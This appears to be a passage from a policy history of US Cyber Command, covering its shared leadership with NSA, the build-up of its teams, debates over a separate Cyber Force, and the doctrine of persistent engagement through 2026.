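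Officials also said that the dual-hat increased tension between NSA's staff and Cyber Command's, because a military operation and an intelligence operation cannot always both succeed. Appointing separate leaders would not end the dispute, because NSA and Cyber Command would still want the same accesses. It would move the dispute to a higher level and give each side its own advocate, which might be fairer.

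NSA is supposed to support all the combatant commands, but its director also leads one of them, Cyber Command. Officials there told GAO that the other commands feared NSA would favor Cyber Command, particularly once it became a full combatant command and therefore their equal. GAO does not describe a case in which this happened, but a commander who didn't get support might never know why.

Secrecy was another problem. NSA shares its tools with several agencies, but its officials told GAO that Cyber Command depended especially heavily on those tools. An attack may leave a copy of the tool on the damaged machine. The victim can then search for it on other networks and perhaps discover NSA's presence there, or reuse it against somebody else.

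Nextgov connects this risk to the Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked NSA hacking tools. In 2017, other attackers used a flaw the leak exposed to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world so the attackers could demand payment. The episode shows how much damage an exposed tool can do, but not that sharing tools with Cyber Command caused the leak.

Some officials also complained that they could not easily tell which organization was paying for what. Cyber Command replied that it tracked the money as the law required.

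The most serious long-run objection may be that the dual-hat slows Cyber Command's move to independence. A command that can use NSA's tools and infrastructure has less reason to spend scarce money on tools and infrastructure of its own. Until it has them, the law forbids separating the two organizations, and the commander can truthfully say that separation would hurt. An arrangement meant to help a new command get started could therefore last indefinitely without anyone showing that it was the best one.

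Defense officials had drawn up their own lists of what the command needed before a split, and they admitted that many items had as much to do with its general growth as with the dual-hat. In 2017 the department was still building a system for the teams to train on demand. It expected the teams to reach full capability by September 2018.

### The attempt of 2020

In August 2017 President Trump announced that Cyber Command would become a full combatant command, and said that his Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, was considering whether to separate it from NSA. The promotion took effect in May 2018. General Paul Nakasone took over both organizations that month, and the department continued to have one officer lead both.

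The government came closest to splitting the posts in December 2020, a few weeks before Trump's first term ended. Officials under Christopher Miller, the acting Secretary of Defense, sent a plan for the split to General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The government had just discovered that hackers had used updates to SolarWinds software to get into several federal departments. It later identified the hackers as Russian intelligence officers. Adam Smith, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned Miller and Milley against the change.

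Military leaders rebuffed the attempt, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. By law, Miller could not certify the split without Milley's agreement. This gave a general a veto over his civilian superior, which is unusual in the American system. It also kept an outgoing administration from rushing a reorganization during a major intrusion and leaving its successor to deal with the results.

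### The Dunford review

In 2022 the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, and the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, commissioned a new review. Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led it. Unlike GAO's survey, the review had a sponsor, Haines, who was responsible for all of the intelligence agencies.

According to the Congressional Research Service, General Timothy Haugh later said the review had concluded that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive", and that the dual-hat "produces better outcomes for the nation". Austin, Haines and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs decided to keep the arrangement. Haugh said the department was working to make it "enduring and sustainable", which suggests that its leaders no longer saw it as temporary.

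This is probably the best evidence for the dual-hat, because the reviewers looked at the question directly and could judge from 12 years of experience. But the public has mostly had to rely on summaries by officials, and Haugh held both posts when he gave his. In 2022, Congress ordered the Defense Department to brief the congressional defense committees every year on relations between NSA and Cyber Command. The Congressional Research Service has since suggested that Congress could also ask for a study by people outside the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

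### Haugh, Hartman and Rudd

| Officer | Service | Ran both organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Gen. Keith Alexander | Army | 2010–2014 |
| Adm. Michael Rogers | Navy | 2014–2018 |
| Gen. Paul Nakasone | Army | 2018–2024 |
| Gen. Timothy Haugh | Air Force | 2024–2025 |
| Lt. Gen. William Hartman (acting) | Army | 2025–2026 |
| Gen. Joshua Rudd | Army | Since March 2026 |

The Defense Department announced on 4 April 2025 that Haugh no longer held either post. It gave no reason. Laura Loomer, a political activist, said she had urged Trump to remove him for disloyalty.

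Haugh's removal showed that a single dismissal can leave both organizations without a leader, a weakness GAO had not listed. Gates's plan for such a gap had relied on the two deputies, but NSA's deputy director, Wendy Noble, lost her post at the same time. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the deputy commander, ran both organizations for about 11 months as a three-star officer in a four-star job.

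People around Trump had revived the idea of a split during the transition to his second term. According to The Record, they informally dropped it in 2025 after senior national security officials concluded that it would take too much time and money. Someone could accept that conclusion and still think that separate leaders would have been better from the start.

Congress added another obstacle in December 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists Section 1508, which bars the use of funds to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander. The Record quotes the section as protecting the commander's "responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" and says this effectively preserves the dual-hat. The quoted words do not mention NSA, so a lawyer might argue that the commander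 could stop leading the agency without losing any authority over Cyber Command.

The new protection may also be temporary. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a similar bill in July 2025, and according to a machine-generated summary on Congress.wiki, it applied only to money for fiscal year 2026. If Section 1508 has the same limit, it does not cover money for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. The conditions in Section 1642 do not depend on a yearly budget.

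Trump nominated Joshua Rudd, the deputy commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, to take over both posts. Rudd had spent most of his career in special operations rather than in signals intelligence or cyber units. At his hearing in January 2026 he called the dual-hat arrangement "a very effective construct" that helped combine cyberspace operations with other kinds of military force. Senator Tommy Tuberville urged him to examine whether the arrangement still met the country's needs. Rudd promised to keep reviewing it and to give objective advice, drawing on the views of both organizations and the people they serve.

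The Senate confirmed him in March by 71 votes to 29, and he became a four-star general (ExecutiveGov). That September, he began a large reorganization of NSA. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the reorganization's effect on relations with Cyber Command is unclear.

By autumn 2026, neither Rudd nor the Defense Department had announced a decision to end the dual-hat. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources it needs for its growing responsibilities. The committee's summary of the bill does not mention the command's tie to NSA, but reviewers could hardly judge what the command needs without asking how much of that NSA still provides.

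## Building the force, from the first teams to the proposals for a separate service, 2012 to 2026

Cyber Command could borrow tools from NSA, but like other joint commands it depended on the armed services for most of its people. This usually works because military units are fairly standard. A general who asks the Army for an infantry battalion knows roughly how many soldiers will come, what weapons they will bring and what they can do. In 2012, groups of network specialists were not standardized in this way. Warner writes that about 11,000 people worked for Cyber Command and the service headquarters under it, but each service organized, trained and equipped them differently. Planners could therefore infer little from the total about how many operations these people could carry out at once.

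Suppose a regional commander's war plan depended on disabling an enemy's air defense network on the first night. Cyber Command might have offered him 40 specialists from the Navy or 40 from the Air Force, but he could not assume that either group knew how to do the job or that one could replace the other. He would probably have planned to bomb the radars instead.

The command had also lacked enough skilled people since it opened in 2010. Alexander told Congress in early 2012 that it was "critically short" of them and that industry wanted to hire the same people. A common standard would at least let the military count its specialists, though it would not produce more of them.

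### The Cyber Mission Force

In late 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the Cyber Mission Force, a set of standardized teams that the services would build for Cyber Command. The plan called for 133 teams with 6,187 posts, an average of about 47 per team. One influential congressman told Alexander that the manpower required was "enormous". The posts were a tiny share of the department's workforce, but the services could not use them for anything else.

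Chuck Hagel, who became Secretary of Defense in 2013, gave Congress the numbers for each type of team.

| Type of team | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| National mission teams | 13 | Help defend the country against a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
| National support teams | 8 | Support the national mission teams |
| Combat mission teams | 27 | Carry out operations for other combatant commanders |
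| Combat support teams | 17 | Support the combat mission teams |
| Cyber protection teams | 68 | Defend the military's networks and its most important systems |

The protection teams made up slightly more than half of the force. Of these, 18 had national missions, 24 worked for the services, and 26 defended the combatant commands and the department's shared networks.

Each service had to build a set number of teams, and the plan defined 42 jobs in the force. Team members took courses at their service's schools and at NSA. Each team then had to meet joint standards as a unit. Alexander said this rigor would keep the teams from endangering other military, diplomatic or intelligence work. He also thought it would help convince Americans that military operations in cyberspace did not infringe on their privacy.

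The services finished forming the teams in October 2016, when all 133 reached initial capability, and brought them to full capability by mid-2018. The department had declared Cyber Command itself fully capable in 2010, almost eight years before its teams were.

Cyber Command also needed headquarters to direct the teams. According to the command's *CNMF History*, the Cyber National Mission Force opened on 17 January 2014 with the 21 national mission and support teams. By May 2018 it had 29 teams in five task forces. It became a sub-unified command in December 2022, the same rank Cyber Command had held for its first eight years. In early 2026 it had about 2,000 military, civilian and contract personnel in 39 teams, ExecutiveGov reports.

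Rogers added a second headquarters in 2015 to oversee the daily operation and defense of the department's networks. It was located with DISA, whose director commanded it. This revived much of the arrangement the department had ended in 2010 when it closed JTF-GNO, except that the new headquarters answered to Cyber Command. It too has since become a sub-unified command, now called the DOD Cyber Defense Command.

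### A full combatant command

The Obama administration began discussing in 2012 whether Cyber Command should become a full combatant command, and the debate became public in early 2016. Congress settled it that December with section 923 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, which called for "a unified combatant command for cyber operations forces". The same act set the conditions for ending the dual-hat, which made the command harder to separate from NSA.

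The elevation took effect on 4 May 2018, when Nakasone replaced Rogers. It removed Strategic Command from the chain of command, so Nakasone reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. Until then, Cyber Command had defended even the military's networks under a Strategic Command operation, Gladiator Phoenix, which Gates had approved in 2011.

The law also gave Cyber Command more power than most combatant commands have. The Congressional Research Service describes the command's authority over budgets, purchasing and personnel management as broadly similar to that of a military department. The command got this authority because it needed specially trained people and unusual equipment, which the services might not supply on their own.

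But the elevation changed little for the members of the teams. The commander already had four stars and still ran NSA as well, and the headquarters stayed at Fort Meade. A sailor on a combat mission team took orders from Cyber Command, but the Navy still recruited, paid and promoted her, and decided where she went next.

### What went wrong with the teams

By 2025 the Pentagon had concluded that this division of labor was not working. That November it announced a new plan for supplying cyber forces, which Asianet Newsable's *Cybercom 2.0* describes. In the announcement, the department acknowledged that the services' usual way of recruiting, training and equipping people suited other kinds of warfare but had not met Cyber Command's needs. Building the 133 teams on schedule had not ensured that the services could keep them full of qualified people.

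Hartman, then acting commander, described some of the reasons to a Senate subcommittee in January 2026. According to The Hans India's *Pentagon sells 'Cyber Command 2.0' overhaul*, he listed duplicated training, heavy administrative work, a demanding pace of operations, and inconsistent pay that could not compete with industry's. The joint standards of 2012 had specified what a team must be able to do but left each service free to run its own schools and pay its own bonuses.

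The services also tend to move people regularly between posts. This makes sense for an infantry officer, who may someday command a brigade and need to understand artillery and supply, but less for someone who has spent three years learning how the control systems of power plants work. If the service sends that person to an unrelated job, the team loses much of what it taught them, and the replacement has to start from the beginning. Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, has criticized the old approach as a "generalist model".

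The force is also small for its workload. Rudd told the House Armed Services Committee that the command conducted about 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 percent more than in 2024. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Operators Are Deployed in Place* (2026) puts the mission force at roughly 6,000 people, close to the number of posts that Carter approved in 2012. A "mission" can be anything from a brief check of one network to an operation lasting months, so the increase in missions is not a direct measure of added work. But Rudd separately told Congress that the force was too small for the threat.

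The War on the Rocks article, by a military lawyer who worked at Cyber Command from 2014 to 2022, describes another problem. When an Army battalion comes home from a deployment, its return triggers health checks and limits on how soon it can go back. A cyber operator may work just as intensely for months but goes home every night, so there is no formal return to trigger these protections. Operators also cannot discuss their work with family. A study of the problem, which Congress ordered in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, found that support for operators was inadequate and put readiness at risk. The Pentagon never delivered the plan that Congress required for fixing this.

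Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that as many as five people who worked at or alongside the command had died by suicide within five weeks that summer. Officials have not established that the deaths were connected. The lawyer wants Congress to require defined rest periods, but acknowledges that commanders may not be able to grant them without more people. The Air Force approved a similar policy for drone crews in 2017, but for years did not have enough people to carry it out.

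The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap* reports confusion at the top of the Pentagon too, where two offices disagree over what counts as a cyber operation. The assistant secretary for cyber policy claims legal responsibility for such operations, while the chief information officer considers them part of cybersecurity and therefore her job. The department had a similar dispute in 1998 over whether network defense was work for technicians or for commanders.

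### More power for the command

The remedy least disruptive to existing institutions is to let Cyber Command control more of the money. Congress gave its commander certain budget responsibilities in the authorization act for fiscal year 2022. Since fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has requested money for the headquarters in the command's own budget line instead of the Army's account. For fiscal year 2025, Congress provided about $2.7 billion: $1.6 billion for operations and maintenance, $1.0 billion for research and testing, and about $110 million for procurement.

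A commander with his own budget can buy software that several teams need without persuading the Navy to rank it above ship repairs. He can also pay for shared training. But the budget does not let him keep a specialist whom the Army wants to move, or promote one whom the Air Force has passed over.

Joshua Stiefel, a former House Armed Services Committee staff member, thinks this approach has reached its limit. He told reporters that he and his colleagues had "tried everything" over almost seven years, and that Congress could not give the command more authority over the problem without taking some from the service chiefs. Stiefel co-chaired a commission that favors a new service, so he had reason to present the alternatives as exhausted. But he is probably right that the remaining problems are mostly about who controls careers, and the services would be reluctant to give up that control.

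### Cyber Command 2.0

The Pentagon's own plan, known as Cyber Command 2.0, keeps cyber personnel in the services but changes how the services manage them. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the plan in the fall of 2025, and the department announced it on 6 November.

Cyber Command 2.0 calls for standard bonuses, new career paths, more specialized teams, schedules that reduce burnout, and recruiting aimed at people with the right abilities. The department is developing a test of recruits' skills and aptitudes to help match them to jobs. A new center for advanced training would teach skills that the services' schools do not cover well enough. MeriTalk's *DOD Eyes Cyber Innovation Warfare Center, Deeper Industry Partnerships* describes another planned body, which would try out new tools and turn what it learned into doctrine and training. Under the plan, someone good at finding flaws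 in the software built into hardware could, in principle, do that for a whole career.

Hartman defended the plan to the senators as the fastest way to build the force the country needed, and said the department had designed it with 2027 in mind. The plan does not require Congress to create a new institution, and operators can continue working while it takes effect.

The senators asked whether the services would cooperate. Sutton acknowledged past frustration and said enforcing common standards would take "hard discussions internal to the building", though Hegseth had given clear direction. Hegseth repeated that direction in an August 2026 video urging commanders to remove bureaucratic obstacles.

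The first serious difficulty was pay. The Army and Air Force had their own incentive programs for cyber personnel, and the Navy had a more limited one. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a single program, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay. It pays people in five jobs for reaching basic, senior and master levels, and pays extra for special duties. The jobs are operating on networks, analyzing targets, developing software, defensive analysis of individual computers, and defensive analysis of whole networks.

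The program, meant to retain skilled people, was supposed to replace the old ones on 1 October. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* that some troops stood to lose between $100 and $1,000 a month. A comparison with the Army's program showed immediate cuts at the basic and senior levels in nearly all five jobs.

The Pentagon avoided this with a memo dated 1 October, the day the program took effect. Under the memo, eligible troops can receive the new pay or their service's old pay, whichever is higher, until 30 September 2027. The department said that more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since June and would get raises, but it declined to give a breakdown. Lawrence writes that it is unclear whether a year will be enough for the others to reach the levels they need.

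The late correction shows how much Cyber Command 2.0 still depends on the services, each of which must submit a revised pay plan by 1 January 2027. A single correction is weak evidence about whether the whole plan will work.

### The case for a separate service

A separate cyber service, usually called a Cyber Force, would recruit, train and promote these specialists itself. Cyber Command would still direct operations, just as Space Command directs forces that the Space Force supplies. This is why Erica Lonergan and Mark Montgomery, who support a new service, deny that creating it would be a judgment on Cyber Command's performance. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war* (2026), they complain that too much of the debate treats it that way.

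Supporters of a separate cyber service argue that cyberspace will always come second in a service that exists mainly to fight on land, at sea or in the air. A general who has to choose between network specialists and tank crews will usually protect the tank crews, and Army promotions will tend to go to people who resemble its generals. A cyber service wouldn't face that choice. Its leaders would have risen through cyber jobs themselves, and could let a good specialist stay in the same field for 20 years.

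Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, also told Defense One's *Cyber Force?* (2026) that the President wants more offensive operations, but that the country does not produce enough forces for both offense and defense.

There are two prominent designs. In 2024 the foundation proposed a service of about 10,000 people with a budget of around $16.5 billion. In June 2026 a commission it formed with the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposed a larger one, with about 33,000 troops, 20,000 of them on active duty. The Record puts the cost of creating the larger force at up to $11 billion. Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, puts the cost at $10 billion and the time needed at one year or more.

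These costs are hard to compare with Cyber Command's $2.7 billion because a new service would also have to pay for salaries, schools and recruiting that the existing services now cover. Part of its budget would presumably come from theirs. The proposed size more than tripled in two years, which suggests that even supporters have not settled who belongs in the new service. The Army and Navy would still need specialists to run their own networks, and any boundary between them and the new force would create disputes.

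### The argument against it

Some critics object mainly to where the new service would go. The 2024 proposal would have placed it under the Army, much as the Marine Corps sits within the Department of the Navy, and so would an amendment by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. A former military official told Defense One that the Army was already hard to run and that cyber work would remain a secondary priority there. The Marine Corps has kept a strong identity inside the Navy's department, so a cyber service would not inevitably be neglected, but the Marines had a long history and many friends in Congress.

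A new service would also take time to help, because it would have to write rules, open schools and move thousands of people while Cyber Command continued its operations. It would still compete with industry for the same specialists. If people leave mainly because of low pay and exhaustion, Congress could address both without creating a service. The case for a new service is stronger if they leave mainly because the existing services manage their careers badly. The public evidence does not clearly show which of these causes matters most.

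The Pentagon has not openly opposed a separate service. Sutton told senators in January that Cyber Command 2.0 and a Cyber Force were separate debates. In June, according to MeriTalk's *Sutton*, she presented Cyber Command 2.0 as a foundation for any future force. The plan's tests, training and career paths could move to a new service. But the two proposals compete for the same officials' attention, and lawmakers who are unsure about a new service can reasonably ask to see whether the cheaper plan works first.

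### Where the proposals stand

The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected Gillibrand's amendment by 14 votes to 13 in June 2026. Nine Democrats and four Republicans supported it, while ten Republicans and four Democrats opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026). Opponents mainly argued that Congress should wait for a study of the proposed service. Congress had already ordered the study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which then expected to finish it later that year. Some of the 14 may therefore have been voting for delay rather than against the service itself.

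The committee's bill does include a smaller reorganization. It would create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks. Starting two years after the law passed, this official would serve as both chief information officer and principal cyber adviser, the two jobs involved in the Pentagon's dispute over cyber operations. The reorganization would not change who trains the teams.

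Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill on 14 July, citing military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version eight days later. The two chambers still have to agree on a common text.

Gillibrand has promised to keep pushing for the service, and Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, calls it "inevitable". Montgomery thinks Congress should create it at the beginning or middle of a presidency, because an administration needs time to build it. Trump's term ends in January 2029.

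## Authority to act and the turn to persistent engagement, 2012 to 2026

Cyber Command and its trained teams also needed authority to act. The 2011 rules still required the President's permission for operations outside military networks, and in late 2012 President Obama set out how the government would decide on such operations.

### Presidential Policy Directive 20

Obama's order, Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), covered cyber operations outside American networks. It is still secret, but Warner quotes a summary that the White House published. The government was to take "the least action necessary to mitigate threats" and to prefer defense and law enforcement. It also had to coordinate cyber operations with its other national security tools, so several departments had a say in each proposal.

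Cyber Command's records of a 2016 operation illustrate how this worked. For targets outside a war zone, the command had to explain its plan to other agencies, any of which could object, or "non-concur". If one did, officials had to negotiate, and the dispute could rise as far as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of the President's most senior advisers. The operation also needed White House approval.

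The other agencies had real interests to protect, as they had shown in the argument over Gladiator Phoenix. The prevailing theory also implied that the United States would rarely attack, in which case a slow process would do little harm.

That theory was deterrence, which means preventing attacks by convincing opponents that the response would harm them more than an attack would benefit them. American strategy had relied on it since the Cold War, and Warner thinks the Joint Chiefs extended it to cyberspace almost by default. Alexander told Congress in 2012 that anyone considering a crippling cyberattack on the country "would be taking a grave risk". A force that exists mainly to make such threats believable can spend most of its time preparing.

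### Intrusions too small to punish

The threat seemed to deter the attacks it was meant to prevent. Alexander was confident that the United States could deter major attacks by other states. But in 2013 he admitted that "we are not deterring the seemingly low-level harassment" of websites, property and data.

Some of this activity was more serious than harassment. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, by then Secretary of Defense, said that intruders had gained access to control systems that ran chemical, electricity and water plants. He warned that coordinated attacks could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor". In 2013 intruders got into the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a huge unclassified network.

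Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the passwords of ten engineers at a power company. Nobody is hurt and the power stays on, so a military response would seem absurd. The next month the service does the same at another company. After three years it may be able to shut down much of the grid, though no single theft would have justified the threatened punishment.

By 2015 Rogers was telling Congress that Russian and Chinese-sponsored intruders had tried to establish a lasting presence in American systems, and had sometimes succeeded. John McCain replied that the country was "not winning the fight in cyberspace" and blamed the Obama administration for seeming timid. Both men still wanted stronger deterrence, which was a reasonable first response, since a threat can fail because nobody believes it. But a more frightening threat would not help much if opponents could get what they wanted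 without triggering retaliation.

In his last testimony, in 2014, Alexander recalled that in 2005 many people had thought of cyber operations as something like nuclear exchanges or commando raids. Since then, he had seen intruders who wanted to stay and defenders who needed days, weeks or months to find and remove them. He called this "continuous, persistent engagement", four years before the phrase became the name of a doctrine.

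### Operation Glowing Symphony

The war against the Islamic State (ISIS) tested the approval process. ISIS used the internet to recruit and spread propaganda. Cyber Command had been attacking its servers with little lasting effect, because new communications hubs appeared almost as soon as old ones went down. In mid-2016 Rogers created Joint Task Force ARES, under Army Cyber Command, to fight the group online. Nakasone commanded the task force that autumn.

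The task force found that the group's media network was less spread out than it looked. ISIS administrators kept returning to a handful of accounts and servers to upload videos, share files, buy services and move money. The task force would need to seize all of them at once to make it hard for the group to rebuild, because if it seized them one by one, the administrators would notice and move the rest.

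The plan, Operation Glowing Symphony, therefore depended on surprise and on hitting every target at once. But the servers were scattered around the world, and Cyber Command's existing permission to act covered only Iraq and Syria, where American forces were fighting. Operations anywhere else had to go through the other agencies and the White House.

Cyber Command later released some of its internal reviews, with parts blacked out. One describes the meetings and briefings as "extremely in-depth and time consuming" for the staffs. A briefing from about two weeks into the operation says the procedures for "deconfliction", which keep agencies from disrupting each other's work, were too immature. Deliberations in the Principals Committee took so long that they delayed some missions. Another briefing says negotiating over objections prevented the command from doing something "as originally designed",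 but what that was is blacked out.

These complaints come from one side. An ambassador who had to explain to a friendly government why Americans had tampered with a server in its capital might have wanted more discussion beforehand. Still, the delays put an operation like this at risk, because one administrator who changed his habits could have spoiled months of preparation.

The task force struck one night in November 2016. According to a National Public Radio account that Warner quotes, it took control of ten central accounts and servers, locked important users out, and then spent five or six hours working through the rest of its targets. Nakasone said he knew within an hour that the operation was succeeding. Over the following months, the task force and its foreign partners kept harassing the group's media outlets.

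ISIS never disappeared from the internet, and the planners had not expected it to. In 2020 Nakasone told Congress that the group had mostly replaced gruesome videos in several languages with text, struggled to publish in anything but Arabic, and had moved to less popular messaging services. He acknowledged that losing territory had also made it harder for the group to operate online. The ground war and the online campaign happened at the same time, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed to these changes.

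### Carter's verdict and Votel's

Carter, who had ordered the online campaign as Secretary of Defense, wrote that he was "largely disappointed" in it. Besides criticizing the intelligence agencies, he said Cyber Command never produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques against ISIS. He had more praise for the international effort to counter the group's propaganda.

General Joseph Votel, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He said cyber operations had protected ground troops by disrupting the enemy's ability to direct its fighters. He called the campaign against the group's media operatives "our first success at true multidomain operations", meaning ones that combine forces from several domains.

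Timing explains part of the disagreement. Carter left office in January 2017, two months after Glowing Symphony began and just as the ground offensive was speeding up. Carter also seems to have hoped for new weapons that would noticeably change the war, while Votel judged cyber operations by how well they supported other forces.

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition against ISIS, gave an example that supports both of them. The coalition knew where the group's main command posts were but not its backups. It used space and cyber capabilities to make the main posts unusable. The commanders moved to their backups, revealing their locations, and the coalition bombed those before working back to the main posts. The operation worked, but it took weeks to plan and its benefits lasted only about a week.

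### New authority in 2018

Three changes in 2018 made it easier for Cyber Command to act. In August, Congress affirmed in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 that secret military operations in cyberspace could count as "traditional military activity". The act largely settled the legal doubt left over from the 1990s and exempted qualifying operations from the covert action procedure.

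The same law encouraged "active defense" against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It let the President order Cyber Command to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks by any of the four, explicitly including attempts to influence American elections.

President Trump put these provisions into effect partly through National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which replaced the procedures of PPD-20. The memorandum is also secret, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of rules closely. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, said of the difference, "Our hands are not tied as they were in the Obama administration."

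The third change, in doctrine, came first. In March 2018 Rogers approved a public paper, known as the Vision Statement, that proposed "persistent engagement". The Defense Department's cyber strategy of that September adopted persistent engagement as the way to carry out an overall strategy it called "defend forward". Cyber Command had argued in public for a more active role months before Congress and the President gave it the authority.

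### The reasoning behind persistent engagement

The argument starts from the failure of deterrence to stop small intrusions. If an opponent can make steady gains without provoking retaliation, a country that waits for an attack serious enough to punish will slowly lose.

Better defenses are not enough either. The department cannot defend all of its millions of devices equally well, while an intruder needs only one weak point and can choose when to attack it. But intruders are vulnerable too. They use servers and accounts that others can find, and they reuse software because writing it takes time.

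Suppose a hostile intelligence service is preparing to break into an American port's network. It rents servers in two countries, adapts malware it has used before and studies the port's staff. Under the older approach, the United States would defend the port and perhaps prosecute or retaliate later. Under persistent engagement, Cyber Command tries to be inside the service's network during these preparations. It may warn the port, publish the malware so that security companies can block it, or disable one of the servers. The service then has to find out what went wrong and protect itself, which leaves it less time to attack.

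Kenneth Rapuano, the Secretary of Defense's principal cyber adviser, called this putting "sand in the gears". The work has to be continuous because an opponent who replaces servers or changes passwords may shut the Americans out without knowing they were there. Rapuano told Congress that American forces therefore had to keep refreshing their access, tools and intelligence.

The weakest step is the claim that this will burden the opponent more than it burdens the United States. A rented server is cheap to replace, but an operation against it may take weeks and reveal access that NSA spent years gaining. The dual-hat officer has to judge this same trade-off. Disruption is most likely to be worthwhile when the target is hard to replace or the timing matters, as in the last days before an election.

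### The election of 2018

The congressional elections of November 2018 were such a deadline. Two years earlier, Russian operatives had tried to divide American voters, and Russian intelligence had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and released them to hurt Hillary Clinton's campaign. To prevent a repeat, Nakasone formed the Russia Small Group from Cyber Command and NSA staff. According to Cyber Command, Timothy Haugh, who then ran the Cyber National Mission Force, and Anne Neuberger, a senior NSA official, led the group.

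The group worked with the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Nakasone later told Congress that Cyber Command had carried out "offensive cyber and information operations" that disrupted people planning to undermine the election. Bolton had publicly confirmed the offensive operations a week before the vote.

No significant foreign interference followed. Unnamed officials told the columnist David Ignatius that the campaign had "frazzled" some of its Russian targets. Senator Mike Rounds, who had received secret briefings, asked Nakasone whether it was fair to say the smooth election was no coincidence. Nakasone replied only that election security had been his organizations' top priority.

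The temporary group then became the permanent Election Security Group. Cyber Command has a similar task for the November 2026 elections. In a 22 September memo, Hegseth told it to work with Homeland Security against foreign cyber threats to the vote, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*.

### Hunting on allies' networks

The Russia Small Group also began "hunt forward" missions, in which another government invites American specialists to look for intruders on its networks. The Americans help the host remove the intruders, and they get to study an opponent's methods, sometimes before the opponent uses them against the United States.

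The specialists have also uploaded malware they found to VirusTotal, a website that security companies use to study malicious files. Once companies can recognize a piece of malware, they can protect customers who have no connection to the mission, and the attacker has to modify the malware or write something new. In 2020 Nakasone called the result the "mass inoculation of millions of systems". By Cyber Command's count, its teams have conducted dozens of these missions since 2018.

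Hunt forward is the easiest part of the doctrine to defend because the host country has agreed to it, nobody has to damage a foreign computer, and outside experts can examine the malware. The claim about "millions of systems" is harder to check, because publishing a sample protects only people whose security software uses it, and only until the attacker changes the malware enough to avoid detection.

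### Whether the doctrine works

Persistent engagement is difficult to judge mainly because success means something did not happen. The Russians may have interfered less in 2018 because Cyber Command stopped them, or because they cared less about a congressional election than a presidential one. Warner admits that it is hard to tell which without Russian records. The best American evidence is also secret, and most of those who describe it in public helped plan or supervise the operations.

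Although Warner is sympathetic to Cyber Command, he calls its offensive achievements "more modest" than its defensive ones. As evidence of the offensive achievements, he cites the defeat of ISIS and opponents' apparent determination to keep cyber conflict below the level of armed conflict. The second could equally support the older theory of deterrence, since opponents may stay below that level because deterrence works against large attacks. Persistent engagement was supposed to reduce the hostile activity that takes place below it.

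China is the hardest case for persistent engagement. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* credits the doctrine with successes against ISIS propaganda, Russian election interference and ransomware groups. But it argues that the same methods cannot substantially reduce Chinese campaigns, because a vast network of contractors, universities and technology companies supports China's military and intelligence hackers. Disabling a few servers would barely slow an operation of that size.

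The record since 2018 gives this argument some support. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook*, an opinion article, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to prepare for attacks on American infrastructure, and says that Russia and China have repeatedly targeted such systems without a meaningful response. If that is right, the United States still faces the kind of intrusion Panetta described in 2012. Secret operations might have prevented worse damage. But the Vision Statement promised to make "most" malicious cyber activity inconsequential, and there is no public sign that this has happened.

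A defender of the doctrine could answer that the government has not tested it fairly. Humpal, Noyes and Valentine (2026), in *Resilience Without Capacity*, support disrupting hostile campaigns before they mature and reject the idea that defense can be purely technical, but they object that the administration is cutting the capacity its strategy depends on. The Cipher Brief says the civilian cyber defense agency has lost nearly 40 percent of its workforce. Hunt forward also needs defenders, because a warning about new malware does little good if nobody at a water company has time to act on it.

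### Escalation and oversight

Persistent engagement requires Americans to be inside foreign networks before any attack. Spying looks so much like preparing an attack that a Russian administrator who finds them there may assume an attack is coming. Rogers treated similar Russian and Chinese footholds in American systems as a threat in 2015. If each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations for war, a crisis that neither wants could become more dangerous.

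Nakasone replied that planners had assessed the risk of escalation for every operation in 2018 and coordinated each one with other agencies. No public evidence suggests that those operations set off a wider conflict. But they took place in peacetime, and an opponent might see the same foothold very differently during a confrontation over Taiwan.

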